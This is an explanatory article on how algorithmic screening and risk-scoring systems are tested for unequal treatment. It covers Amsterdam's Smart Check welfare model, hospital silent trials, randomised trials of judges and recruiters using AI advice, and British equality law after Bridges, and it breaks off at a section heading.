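A welfare office can hardly recruit people to apply for benefits the way a police force can pay volunteers to walk past its cameras, so it has to test screening software on real applicants. It can do this in a shadow run, which affects nobody, or in a pilot, in which the scores help decide who faces an investigation. Amsterdam did both, or nearly so, with a model called Smart Check, and the two tests pointed to bias in opposite directions. Outsiders can follow the project closely because the city took the rare step of disclosing the model, its code and results by group. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service, notes that independent evaluations of deployed systems in employment and welfare are comparatively few.

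### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to the investigations department. Investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and the applicant may have to wait longer for the money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures reported in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted its screening model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first check. It also wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them.

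Amsterdam's data scientists trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out sex, nationality and age. It was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a score mostly by adding a separate contribution from each feature, so staff could see which features had raised an applicant's score. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

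According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and someone from the income department made the decision, so a flag alone did not lead to rejection. Staff could also refer applications that the model had passed.

The training data was not representative of the people the model would screen. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. The city also admitted that its staff had applied the label subjectively.

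### The original model's errors

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of a whole group flagged by mistake, and rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on efficiency. The choice mattered because the original model treated different groups of applicants worse depending on the measure used.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
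| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |

Lighthouse Reports does not name the dataset behind these figures, but they probably come from past investigations that the city used for training and testing. Dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the proportion of the group that did not need investigating, which is about 40% for non-Dutch people and 53% for Dutch people. The other 60% and 47% were investigation-worthy, which fits the training data. The figures could instead come from a later check on applications from 2021 and 2022. The ratio between the two false positive shares is 1.29, close to the 30% difference that Lighthouse Reports gives for that check.

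The model also missed about 41% of the non-Dutch people who needed investigating and 56% of the Dutch people who did. It flagged non-Dutch people more often, whether or not anything was wrong with their applications.

The city's chosen measure, the false positive share, made this disparity look smaller than the false positive rate did. A blameless non-Dutch person was 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as a blameless Dutch person, but the false positive share was only 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch people, because a smaller proportion of them had a blameless record in the data. If investigators had wrongly labelled some blameless non-Dutch people as worth investigating, the model's flags on them would count as correct, and the measure would understate the harm further.

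### A check without consequences

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, and their findings had no effect on the applicants. This was close to a shadow run, but it used recent applications rather than new ones as they arrived.

The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its own caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before replacing a human process. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Lighthouse Reports judged the model more biased against vulnerable groups than the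 caseworkers were.

### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to repair the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Count the training cases for each combination of group and label.
2. Calculate how many there would be if the label were unrelated to the group.
3. Divide the expected number by the actual number to get a weight for every case in that combination.
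4. Train the model again, multiplying the penalty for each error by the weight of the case.
5. Test the new model on ordinary, unweighted cases.

The table applies this to 1,000 invented cases, half of them investigation-worthy.

| Group and label | Actual cases | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 200 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 160 | 200 | 1.25 |
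| Western, investigation-worthy | 260 | 300 | 1.15 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 340 | 300 | 0.88 |

Before weighting, 60% of the non-Western cases and 43% of the Western ones are investigation-worthy. After weighting, both figures are 50%, so inferring who is non-Western doesn't help the model predict which training cases are investigation-worthy. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions as in this example.

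Nationality was not one of the 15 features, so reweighting could affect scores only through features correlated with it. If non-Western applicants in the training data tended to have more registered addresses, the new model would attach less risk to having many addresses for every applicant. A correction for nationality can therefore change the scores of parents, women or any other group. Reweighting also assumes that the difference in labels reflects bias. If non-Western applicants really had made errors more often, reweighting would make their scores too low.

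The repair seemed to succeed on the 2021–22 applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city's bias analysis had not covered parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still discriminate against women with a migration background even if it treated migrants fairly overall.

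### The pilot, and why the city stopped

Amsterdam ran a live pilot of the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's website gives an April start. The bias changed direction in the pilot. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and those prompted by the model were hardly more likely to find a problem than those started by caseworkers.

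The city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The account by Lighthouse Reports deserves more weight because Lighthouse published the data behind its analysis, while the platform gives no figures.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, ended the project in late November 2023. He had required that the city be able to rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, and it could not. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters that the city could not "definitely" say "this is not discriminating". The team wanted about another year of testing, but the project already had determined opponents. One was the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates,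 which had called in March 2022 for the project to end. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

No pilot of this size could have met the condition. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of each sex. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would still run from −3.5 to +3.5 percentage points, so a substantial disparity in either direction would remain possible. Another year of applications at the same rate would have reduced the margin of error to between 1.5 and 2 points. The city needed to decide beforehand how large a gap it would tolerate and then run the pilot long enough to detect a gap of that size.

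Stopping was still reasonable, since the model led to more investigations without finding problems more reliably. But the city went back to caseworkers whose errors, by its own analysis, fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times.

### Why did the bias change direction?

Chance could account for much of the reversal. If the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, a 22% relative difference in wrong flags would be statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged at least about 18% of the men. If it wrongly flagged 10% of them, the gap would be 2.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −1 to +5. Lighthouse Reports found reversals for most of the groups it compared, but the groups overlap. Most people with a non-Western nationality are also non-Dutch, so the reversals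 for those two groups are largely the same finding.

A threshold that is too low can also reverse the gap between groups. If the model flagged everybody, the share of each group wrongly flagged would equal the share who did not need investigating. In the original model's figures, that is 40% of non-Dutch people and 53% of Dutch people, so Dutch people would be worse off. At the threshold of 0.56, non-Dutch people were worse off, by 18% to 14%. The gap therefore reverses at some threshold below 0.56, even with the same model and the same people. Lighthouse Reports inferred from the large number of false positives that the pilot's threshold was too low, but treated the reversal as a separate puzzle. The two may be connected. Even if the threshold stayed the same, reweighting or a change in applicants could have pushed more scores above it. The effect would be weaker if the two groups in the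 pilot needed investigating at similar rates.

The applicants certainly differed, since the earlier check covered eleven months of applications and the pilot covered a few months of a later year. A correction that exactly balanced the groups in one set of applicants could overshoot in another. The gap between men and women also reversed, although the city had not reweighted by sex. This supports either the difference in applicants or chance as the explanation, but the correction for nationality could also have reversed the gap as a side effect.

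Analysts can separate the effect of the new model from that of the new applicants by running both versions of the model on both sets of applications. The city gave Lighthouse Reports results in this form. However, the comparison relies partly on guesses about applicants whom only the original model would have flagged during the pilot, because no flag triggered an investigation of them.

The labels are also suspect, since a flag counts as wrong only when an investigator says so. If investigators found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants, fewer of the flags on those applicants would count as mistakes, and the model would appear biased against Dutch people. The same habit would explain why the city found that caseworkers appeared biased against Dutch people. The city could have tested this by having two investigators separately judge a sample of files with names and nationalities removed,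 then comparing their verdicts.

The figures themselves are somewhat uncertain. European data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters sent it their code, and officials ran it on the real data and returned totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it believes this arrangement is the first of its kind. The city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its new results for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding would explain. Lighthouse Reports found the results substantively the same, so the discrepancy is unlikely to explain a reversal across several groups, but it casts doubt on small differences.

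The evidence is not enough to determine how much each cause contributed. The low threshold is the best-supported explanation for the extra flags, and chance is the hardest explanation to rule out for the reversal.

The pilot showed that equal results on the 2021–22 applications did not guarantee equal results on new ones, and that the model did not reduce investigations at its chosen threshold. The pilot did not show that Smart Check had a lasting bias against women or Dutch nationals, or that it was less fair than caseworkers would have been in the same months. For that, the city needed caseworkers to screen the same applications independently. The Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old process. According to the Algorithm Register entry, employees checked applications only after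 the model had labelled them, which may explain both accounts. Because the employees already knew the model's answer, their checks were not an independent comparison.

### The people nobody investigated

A welfare office learns whether an application was sound only if somebody investigates it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains more generally that when outcomes exist only for the people a process selected, accuracy calculated from those outcomes can be misleading. In bail decisions, for example, nobody observes whether defendants a judge kept in jail would have reoffended.

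Selection rates can be calculated without knowing outcomes. Amsterdam's false positive share and the false discovery rate require outcomes only for people the model flagged. The false positive rate and the false negative rate also require outcomes for people it did not flag. The Amsterdam data counted an unflagged applicant as blameless if caseworkers had also seen no need for an investigation. The model and the caseworkers can both be wrong about an applicant, especially when the model has learned from caseworkers' past decisions.

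The remedy is to investigate a random sample of the people the model did not flag. Take two groups of 1,000 applicants. The model flags 200 in each, and investigators find that 80 of the flags in each group were mistakes, so the groups look identical. The office then investigates 200 of the 800 unflagged people in each group, chosen at random, and finds problems with 8 applications in group A and 24 in group B. Each person checked stands for four, so the model missed about 32 people in group A and 96 in group B. The false negative rates are:

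A: 32 / (120 + 32) = 21%

B: 96 / (120 + 96) = 44%

A person in group A whose application has a problem is therefore much more likely to face an investigation than someone in group B with the same problem. The flagged cases alone did not show this difference. The estimates are rough, with intervals of about 10% to 34% for group A and 34% to 54% for group B, but they are based on evidence rather than the assumption that every application the model passed was free of problems.

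The sample requires investigating 400 people whom nobody suspects. An office can reduce the burden by starting with the documents it already holds and calling people in only if something is missing. It can also check more people just below the threshold and fewer with very low scores, provided it records each person's chance of selection and weights the results to match. Investigators should not know which files came from the sample, or they may check them less carefully. The sample can also be used as training data, since it includes the kind of applicant that earlier caseworkers never sent for investigation.

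Checking a sample works in welfare because the correct answer about an application exists even if nobody investigates it. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes this from cases in which the outcome never occurs for people the system turns down. For example, a lender cannot investigate a rejected applicant to find out whether they would have repaid. It would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject, or accept a range of possible repayment rates that depends on its assumptions.

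### Shadow runs in hospitals

Shadow runs suit hospitals because patients' outcomes often become known within hours or days, regardless of what the software predicts. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call these runs "silent trials" in *Artificial intelligence in context* and identify a major gap in local evidence of how medical AI performs and whether it treats patients equitably. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes checks for bias across patient groups as a core requirement of such trials.

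A typical shadow run stores each prediction until the outcome is known. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, for instance, a children's hospital ran a length-of-stay model on 1,052 admissions over six months. Clinicians could not see the predictions, so they could not adjust a child's discharge to match.

*P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a shadow run with results by patient group. The model estimates every half-hour whether a child in intensive care is about to deteriorate badly enough to need, for example, resuscitation or an unplanned breathing tube. It ran silently for 90 days at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia in early 2026, covering 1,005 patients, 62 of whom had a total of 99 such events. The model gave at least an hour's warning of 73% of the events, compared with 39%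 for the hospital's existing automated tool and 23% for staff meetings that identified high-risk patients.

| Patients | Events detected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| White | 83% | 72–93% |
| Black | 57% | 33–81% |
| Other races | 69% | 50–85% |
| Male | 72% | 60–83% |
| Female | 73% | 59–88% |

The difference between white and Black patients was 26 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.07. Tweedy and colleagues wrote that the model "exhibited fairness" because no difference was statistically significant, though they acknowledged that some groups had too few events for a firm conclusion. Calling the model fair on that basis is too generous. The width of the interval for Black patients suggests that they had only about 20 of the events. If white patients had about 45, a test of this size would miss a true 26-point gap roughly half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would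 require around 50 events in each group, which would take seven to eight months to collect in this unit. Detecting a 10-point gap would take more than three years. Some patients also had several events, which makes the effective sample even smaller.

The result is therefore a warning sign that justifies a longer silent run before the alerts go live. The model was worse at predicting events soon after admission, when it had little information about the patient. Half of the events it missed occurred within about 25 hours of admission, while half of those it caught occurred within about 151 hours. If Black children's events tended to come earlier in their stay, that could explain part of the gap. The hospital could check by comparing the model's performance between groups on events that occurred at similar times after admission.

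The outcome labels in a silent trial can still be unreliable. *The silent trial* tested a model for detecting a blocked kidney and counted a case as positive if the child had surgery. Surgery depends on the surgeon's judgement and the family's preferences. If surgeons operate less readily on children from one group, more of the model's correct warnings about those children will count as mistakes. The Philadelphia study has a similar problem, because a case does not count as an event if staff prevented the child from deteriorating.

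### What shadow runs and pilots can each detect

| Question | Shadow run | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Which real people does the system flag? | Answers it | Answers it |
| Are the flags correct? | Answers it if someone checks the cases | Answers it, but the flag may influence the person checking |
| Do staff act on flags differently for different groups? | Cannot answer it | Can answer it |
| Do applicants or patients change their behaviour? | Cannot answer it | Can answer it |
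| Is the system fairer than the existing process? | Can answer it, because both handle the same cases | Can answer it only if the old process also continues |

A pilot's labels are less trustworthy because the system being tested can influence them. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. A patient counted as having a suspected infection if staff ordered a body fluid culture and gave antibiotics. The alerts were live, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order both, which would help make the alert count as correct. If doctors acted on alerts more often for some patients, the software would seem more accurate for those patients.

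A live version of the software and a silent one can run side by side, as they did in those hospitals. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one kept scoring the same patients in the background, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two. With the new version, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, depending on the health system. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far more alerts than it expected, or miss far more patients. This is a reason to do a shadow run at each site.

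Amsterdam could have reversed this arrangement by having caseworkers record their own verdict on each of the 1,600 applications before seeing the model's. The city would then have known whether the caseworkers' errors or the model's fell more unequally across demographic groups among the same applicants that summer.

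## Randomised trials of people deciding with AI

Software can give the same advice about two demographic groups and still contribute to unequal decisions, because a person usually decides whether to follow it. Suppose a risk score recommends detention for 20 of every 100 people in both groups. If judges follow 90% of those recommendations for one group and 50% for the other, they will detain 18 people per 100 in the first group on the score's advice and 10 in the second. A test of the score alone would miss this disparity. Such a test can also overstate the harm from a biased score, since judges may ignore its advice.

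A randomised trial can measure how people use AI advice. For each case, the organisers randomly choose whether the decision-maker sees the software's output, then compare the decisions made with and without it.

### Measuring a change in the gap

To find out whether AI makes decisions more or less equal, the organisers calculate the gap between groups in each arm and subtract one gap from the other. The example below is an invented trial of a score that judges use.

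| | Without the score | With the score | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A detained | 30% | 25% | −5 |
| Group B detained | 36% | 34% | −2 |
| Gap (points) | 6 | 9 | +3 |

Judges detain fewer people from both groups when they see the score, but the gap between the groups' detention rates grows from 6 points to 9. A court could reasonably keep using the score, because withdrawing it would put more people from both groups in jail. It should still find out why group B benefits less. Both results should be reported, because the gap alone would make the score look harmful and the fall in detention alone would hide that group B benefited less.

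Measuring that change reliably takes a very large trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point gap that exists without the score, a study needs about 960 people in each group, or 1,900 in all. To have the same chance of detecting the 3-point change, it needs about 7,400 people from each group in each arm, or 30,000 in all. The trial must be larger because the change is calculated from four uncertain percentages instead of two, and because halving an effect quadruples the number of people needed. If group B makes up a tenth of the cases, the total rises to about 87,000.

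Organisers can also randomise staff instead of cases. A judge who sees the score in half of all cases may learn what it tends to recommend and use that knowledge in the other half, which would make the score's effect look smaller than it is. Randomising judges avoids this, but a court with 20 judges has only 20 units to compare, however many cases they hear.

### Laboratory experiments

In an early experiment, Green and Chen (*Disparate Interactions*, 2019) asked 554 online workers to estimate the chance that defendants would commit a crime or miss court if released before trial. Each worker read 25 profiles from a set of 500 real defendants whose behaviour after release was on record. The profiles gave race, sex, age, the alleged offence and criminal history. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a risk score, which used neither race nor sex.

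Green and Chen measured the score's influence on the estimates for each defendant as:

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average estimate by workers who didn't see the score, t is the average estimate by workers who did, and r is the score. If the average estimate is 40% without the score and 47% with a score of 50%, the influence is 0.7. When the score was higher than the average estimate without it, its influence averaged 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants (p = 0.02). When the score was lower, its influence was about 0.6 for both groups.

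Scores above the unaided estimate raised workers' estimates by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a small difference with a p-value of 0.076. Green and Chen also report a p-value of 0.003 from treating every prediction as independent, but that overstates the certainty because many workers judged the same defendants. Workers who saw the score had a false positive rate of 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants. It is unclear whether the score caused that gap, because for both races it moved workers' false positive rate about 39% of the way from the unaided rate to the score's own rate.

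Part of the unequal treatment probably came from workers counting criminal history twice. They set their estimates above the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white ones. After Green and Chen controlled for other characteristics, these increases were significantly associated with prior arrests and convictions, but not with race. The score already included prior arrests and convictions, and Black defendants had more of them on average. Training could address this by telling staff which facts the score already includes.

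Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how people respond to biased AI advice. Their 528 participants screened applicants for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each scenario had two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men with similar qualifications, plus one unqualified candidate. Participants had four minutes to choose three for interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two from one pair and one from the other.

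Participants received no AI advice in the first scenario. In the others, they saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderately biased recommendations either matched preferences measured in real language models or reversed them, and the severely biased ones favoured candidates from only one group. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured the white candidates.

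| AI advice | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe, against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

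Participants followed severely biased advice 85% to 91% of the time, whichever race it favoured, and so passed on the software's bias. Unlike Green and Chen's workers, they did not clearly follow the advice more readily for one race than another.

Scepticism about the AI's advice gave participants limited protection against its bias. For high-status jobs, participants who called the advice poor were still 45 points less likely to favour white candidates when the advice was severely biased against those candidates. Those who called the advice unimportant mostly resisted severe bias that matched stereotypes about race and status, but not severe bias that contradicted them. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the study's lead author, Kyra Wilson, said, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."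 Participants had little chance to notice a pattern, even in bias as obvious as recommending every candidate of one race, because each saw it in only one scenario.

Wilson and colleagues also had some participants first take an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that employers use in bias training. These participants made choices that ran against stereotypes about 13 points more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result is too weak to justify relying on such training to correct a biased tool.

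The design probably overstates the AI's influence on many real decisions. When four candidates are equally good, following the advice saves time without leading to a worse choice. A recruiter has a reason to overrule the advice when another candidate is clearly better. Still, recruiters often face several similar applicants and have little time, and a biased recommendation could matter most in those conditions.

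### A risk score in court

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) on real decisions. The PSA uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that someone under arrest will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula turns the ratings into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond (release on a signed promise to return). From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the judge the PSA only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not choose who got a score.

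*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The judge required cash bail from the following shares of people, calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 25.2% (238 of 943) | 25.6% (243 of 948) |
| Women | 20.9% (41 of 196) | 16.2% (33 of 204) |
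| Men | 26.4% (197 of 747) | 28.2% (210 of 744) |
| Non-white men | 28.7% (105 of 366) | 29.9% (110 of 368) |
| White men | 24.1% (92 of 381) | 26.6% (100 of 376) |

The overall rate barely changed, but the gap between men and women grew from 5.5 points to 12.0. The 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from about −2 to +16 points, so the raw counts are consistent with no change. Imai and colleagues also used a model to compare men and women with the same underlying risk, and found a significant increase in the gap among people who would commit a violent crime if released on a signature bond. This group made up less than a tenth of the sample, and only 109 people in the whole trial committed a new violent crime, so the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

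Among men, the gap between non-white and white arrestees shrank from 4.5 points to 3.3, with an interval for the change of about −10 to +8 points. Imai and colleagues conclude that the PSA had little effect on racial differences. But a trial of this size had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the change was about 13 points or more, so it could have missed a substantial effect in either direction.

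Combining groups can hide effects too. Almost all of the fall in cash bail among women came from non-white women, for whom it fell from 21% (17 of 81) to 8% (6 of 73). For white women it stayed at 21%. Imai and colleagues did not estimate these effects separately because there were too few women. A difference found only by looking through the table may well be due to chance, but this one would be worth checking in the full data.

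*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results for the whole trial. The PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people it rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge saw the PSA and 58% when the judge did not. Measures of racial fairness did not change significantly, and the summary concludes from this that the PSA "simply had no effect". A non-significant result does not justify so strong a conclusion. The summary covers race but not sex, so the apparent widening of the gap between men and women remains unconfirmed.

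### Finding wrongful decisions when some outcomes are missing

Bail decisions have the same problem of missing outcomes as welfare investigations. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that researchers can still use random assignment to find out whether the AI changes the number of mistakes.

Because of randomisation, both arms should contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. In the counts from Imai and colleagues, 52.4% of people in the arm without the PSA received a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 53.1% in the arm with the PSA. False positives are the rest of this group, the people who had to pay needlessly, so their share was 0.7 points lower with the PSA, even though the share itself is unknown in both arms. The margin of error is about 4.5 points, so this is consistent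 with no change.

Researchers can do the same subtraction within each demographic group to measure whether AI widens the gap between groups in wrongful decisions, as well as in decisions overall. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that AI did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy for white or non-white people, or for women or men.

They also estimated that the PSA alone would have required cash bail needlessly more often than the judge did, especially from non-white people. But when the judge saw the PSA, the judge still gave a signature bond to 48% of the people for whom it recommended cash bail, and agreed with its recommendations only 5.6 percentage points more often than without it. Treating the recommendations as decisions would therefore have greatly overstated the PSA's effect on non-white arrestees in this court.

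*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Green and Chen report that Kentucky made a risk score part of every pretrial decision in 2011. The score recommended release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back. Researchers running a trial that ended soon after launch could have mistaken that temporary rise for a lasting change.

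### AI that conducts the interview

AI can also affect a decision by changing the information that people see. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

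Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) quotes results showing that AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number still employed after 30 days by 17%. These averages do not show which groups benefited. If half the applicants are women and 10% of each sex get offers after a human interview, a 12% increase could bring both sexes to 11.2%, or it could bring men to 12.4% and leave women at 10%. A trial with 20,000 such applicants in each arm would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 1.7 percentage points in the gap between men's and women's offer rates, so it could distinguish these outcomes if the organisers compared offers by sex.

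Jabarian told Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, that applicants reported gender discrimination half as often after an AI interview as after a human one. These reports are evidence of how applicants experienced the interview, which matters because people who expect unfair treatment may perform worse or withdraw. They are weak evidence about hiring decisions, since applicants cannot see how the recruiter judged anyone else. Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone* notes that there was no evidence of discrimination by the human recruiters. An AI interviewer's questions or speech recognition could also put speakers of one dialect at a disadvantage without their noticing.

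### Experiments on online products

Online companies run randomised trials constantly, under the name of A/B tests, by showing different versions of a product to different users. They usually compare averages. In 2020 LinkedIn researchers proposed checking inequality as well. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, applied the Atkinson index, which economists use to measure income inequality, to thousands of the company's experiments. The index has a setting for how heavily inequality counts. At one common setting, with x as the benefit each user receives, it is:

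A = 1 − (average of √x)² / (average of x)

Suppose every user gets four messages a month from recruiters. In a new version, half get one and half get nine. The average rises from 4 to 5, which an ordinary A/B test would count as a success. But the average of the square roots is (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, and 2² = 4, so A = 1 − 4/5 = 0.2, up from zero. By this measure, the new version is no better than giving everybody four messages, 20% fewer than its average of five.

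The calculation needs no information about anyone's sex or ethnicity, which companies may not hold, but this also means it cannot identify a disparity between demographic groups. If women get one message and men nine, and a new version reverses this, the index stays at 0.2. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022), a later paper from LinkedIn, addresses this gap with group comparisons and alerts for A/B tests, which the company built into a platform called Every Member.

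### Real stakes and the human baseline

The laboratory participants relied on AI much more than the judge in Dane County did. Green and Chen's workers gave the score more weight than their own judgement, but they were laypeople with a short profile and a possible bonus of $2. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account and sometimes heard from lawyers about the person's job and family. Judges are also responsible for their decisions, and a mistake can put someone in jail or endanger the public. Laboratory results are therefore a poor guide to how often professionals will follow advice, though they are useful for finding ways that advice could affect groups unequally. The judge's independence also does not show that recruiters would resist biased advice, because screening many similar CVs is closer to the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. An employer could test whether its own recruiters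 resist such advice by withholding the AI's recommendations from them in randomly chosen cases.

Even a large trial of real decisions compares the AI only with the human process it joins or replaces. Without the PSA, the judge in Dane County required cash bail from 28.7% of non-white men and 24.1% of white men. The two groups may have faced different charges, so these figures do not establish discrimination, but a tool that leaves the gap unchanged is not necessarily fair. A tool can also narrow a gap simply because the old process was bad. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which human recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases that were absent from the AI's. An employer who wants the fairest available process could add a third arm to a trial, in which recruiters work without AI but follow fixed questions and scoring rules.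 If that narrows the gap as much as the AI does, the employer can improve its hiring without the software.

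## Legal duties to test, and the rights of the people tested on

Few laws require anyone to test an AI system for unequal treatment. British public bodies must make reasonable enquiries about bias before they use an AI system. European developers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias from December 2027 at the earliest. New York City requires a yearly audit of some hiring tools. Colorado repealed a broader duty before it took effect. Other rules protect people affected by live tests, and some of those protections make disparities harder to find.

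### Bridges and the duty to find out

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, known as the public sector equality duty, requires British public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups. *Bridges v South Wales Police* applied this duty to software. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was not on a watchlist, was near police face recognition cameras in Cardiff in December 2017 and March 2018, during a pilot that scanned an estimated 500,000 faces.

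A lower court rejected his claim. According to the Court of Appeal's *R Bridges v CC South Wales ors Press Summary* (2020), its reason was that nobody had suggested, when the pilot began, that the software might be biased. The appeal judges thought this put "the cart before the horse". Their reasoning, in the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A policy that looks neutral may still affect some groups disproportionately, so a public body must think about this in advance.
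2. If it doesn't know the likely effect, it must take reasonable steps to find out, though the law does not demand the impossible.
3. An expert had given evidence that face recognition programs can sometimes be biased.
4. The police had "never sought to satisfy themselves, either directly or by way of independent verification", about their own program, as Mondaq's *Court rules AI breaks equality laws* quotes the judges. They had therefore breached the duty.

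The lower court had also relied on the fact that an officer checked each match before police stopped anyone. The appeal judges rejected this reasoning because the duty concerns what a public body does beforehand, and because people misidentify faces too. The manufacturer had refused to disclose details of its software, citing commercial confidentiality, but this did not excuse the police because they could not delegate their duty.

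The judges in *Bridges* found no clear evidence that the software was biased, so a public body can break the law by failing to test software even if it is fair. A body that tests properly and finds a disparity may have met this duty, but using the software could still be unlawful discrimination. *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) treats the case as guidance on whether the government or the person affected must test an algorithm. After *Bridges*, the public body has to make the enquiries, which is sensible because a passer-by has no access to the software. The duty also continues while the software is in use. The Law Gazette reports that the breach covered both deployments and was continuing at the time of the ruling.

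The judgment does not specify how many people a test must include or how large a gap is acceptable. The duty does not apply to private employers unless they carry out public functions. Rejected applicants can sue private employers for discrimination, which gives employers a reason to test but does not require them to.

### Essex Police's equality assessment

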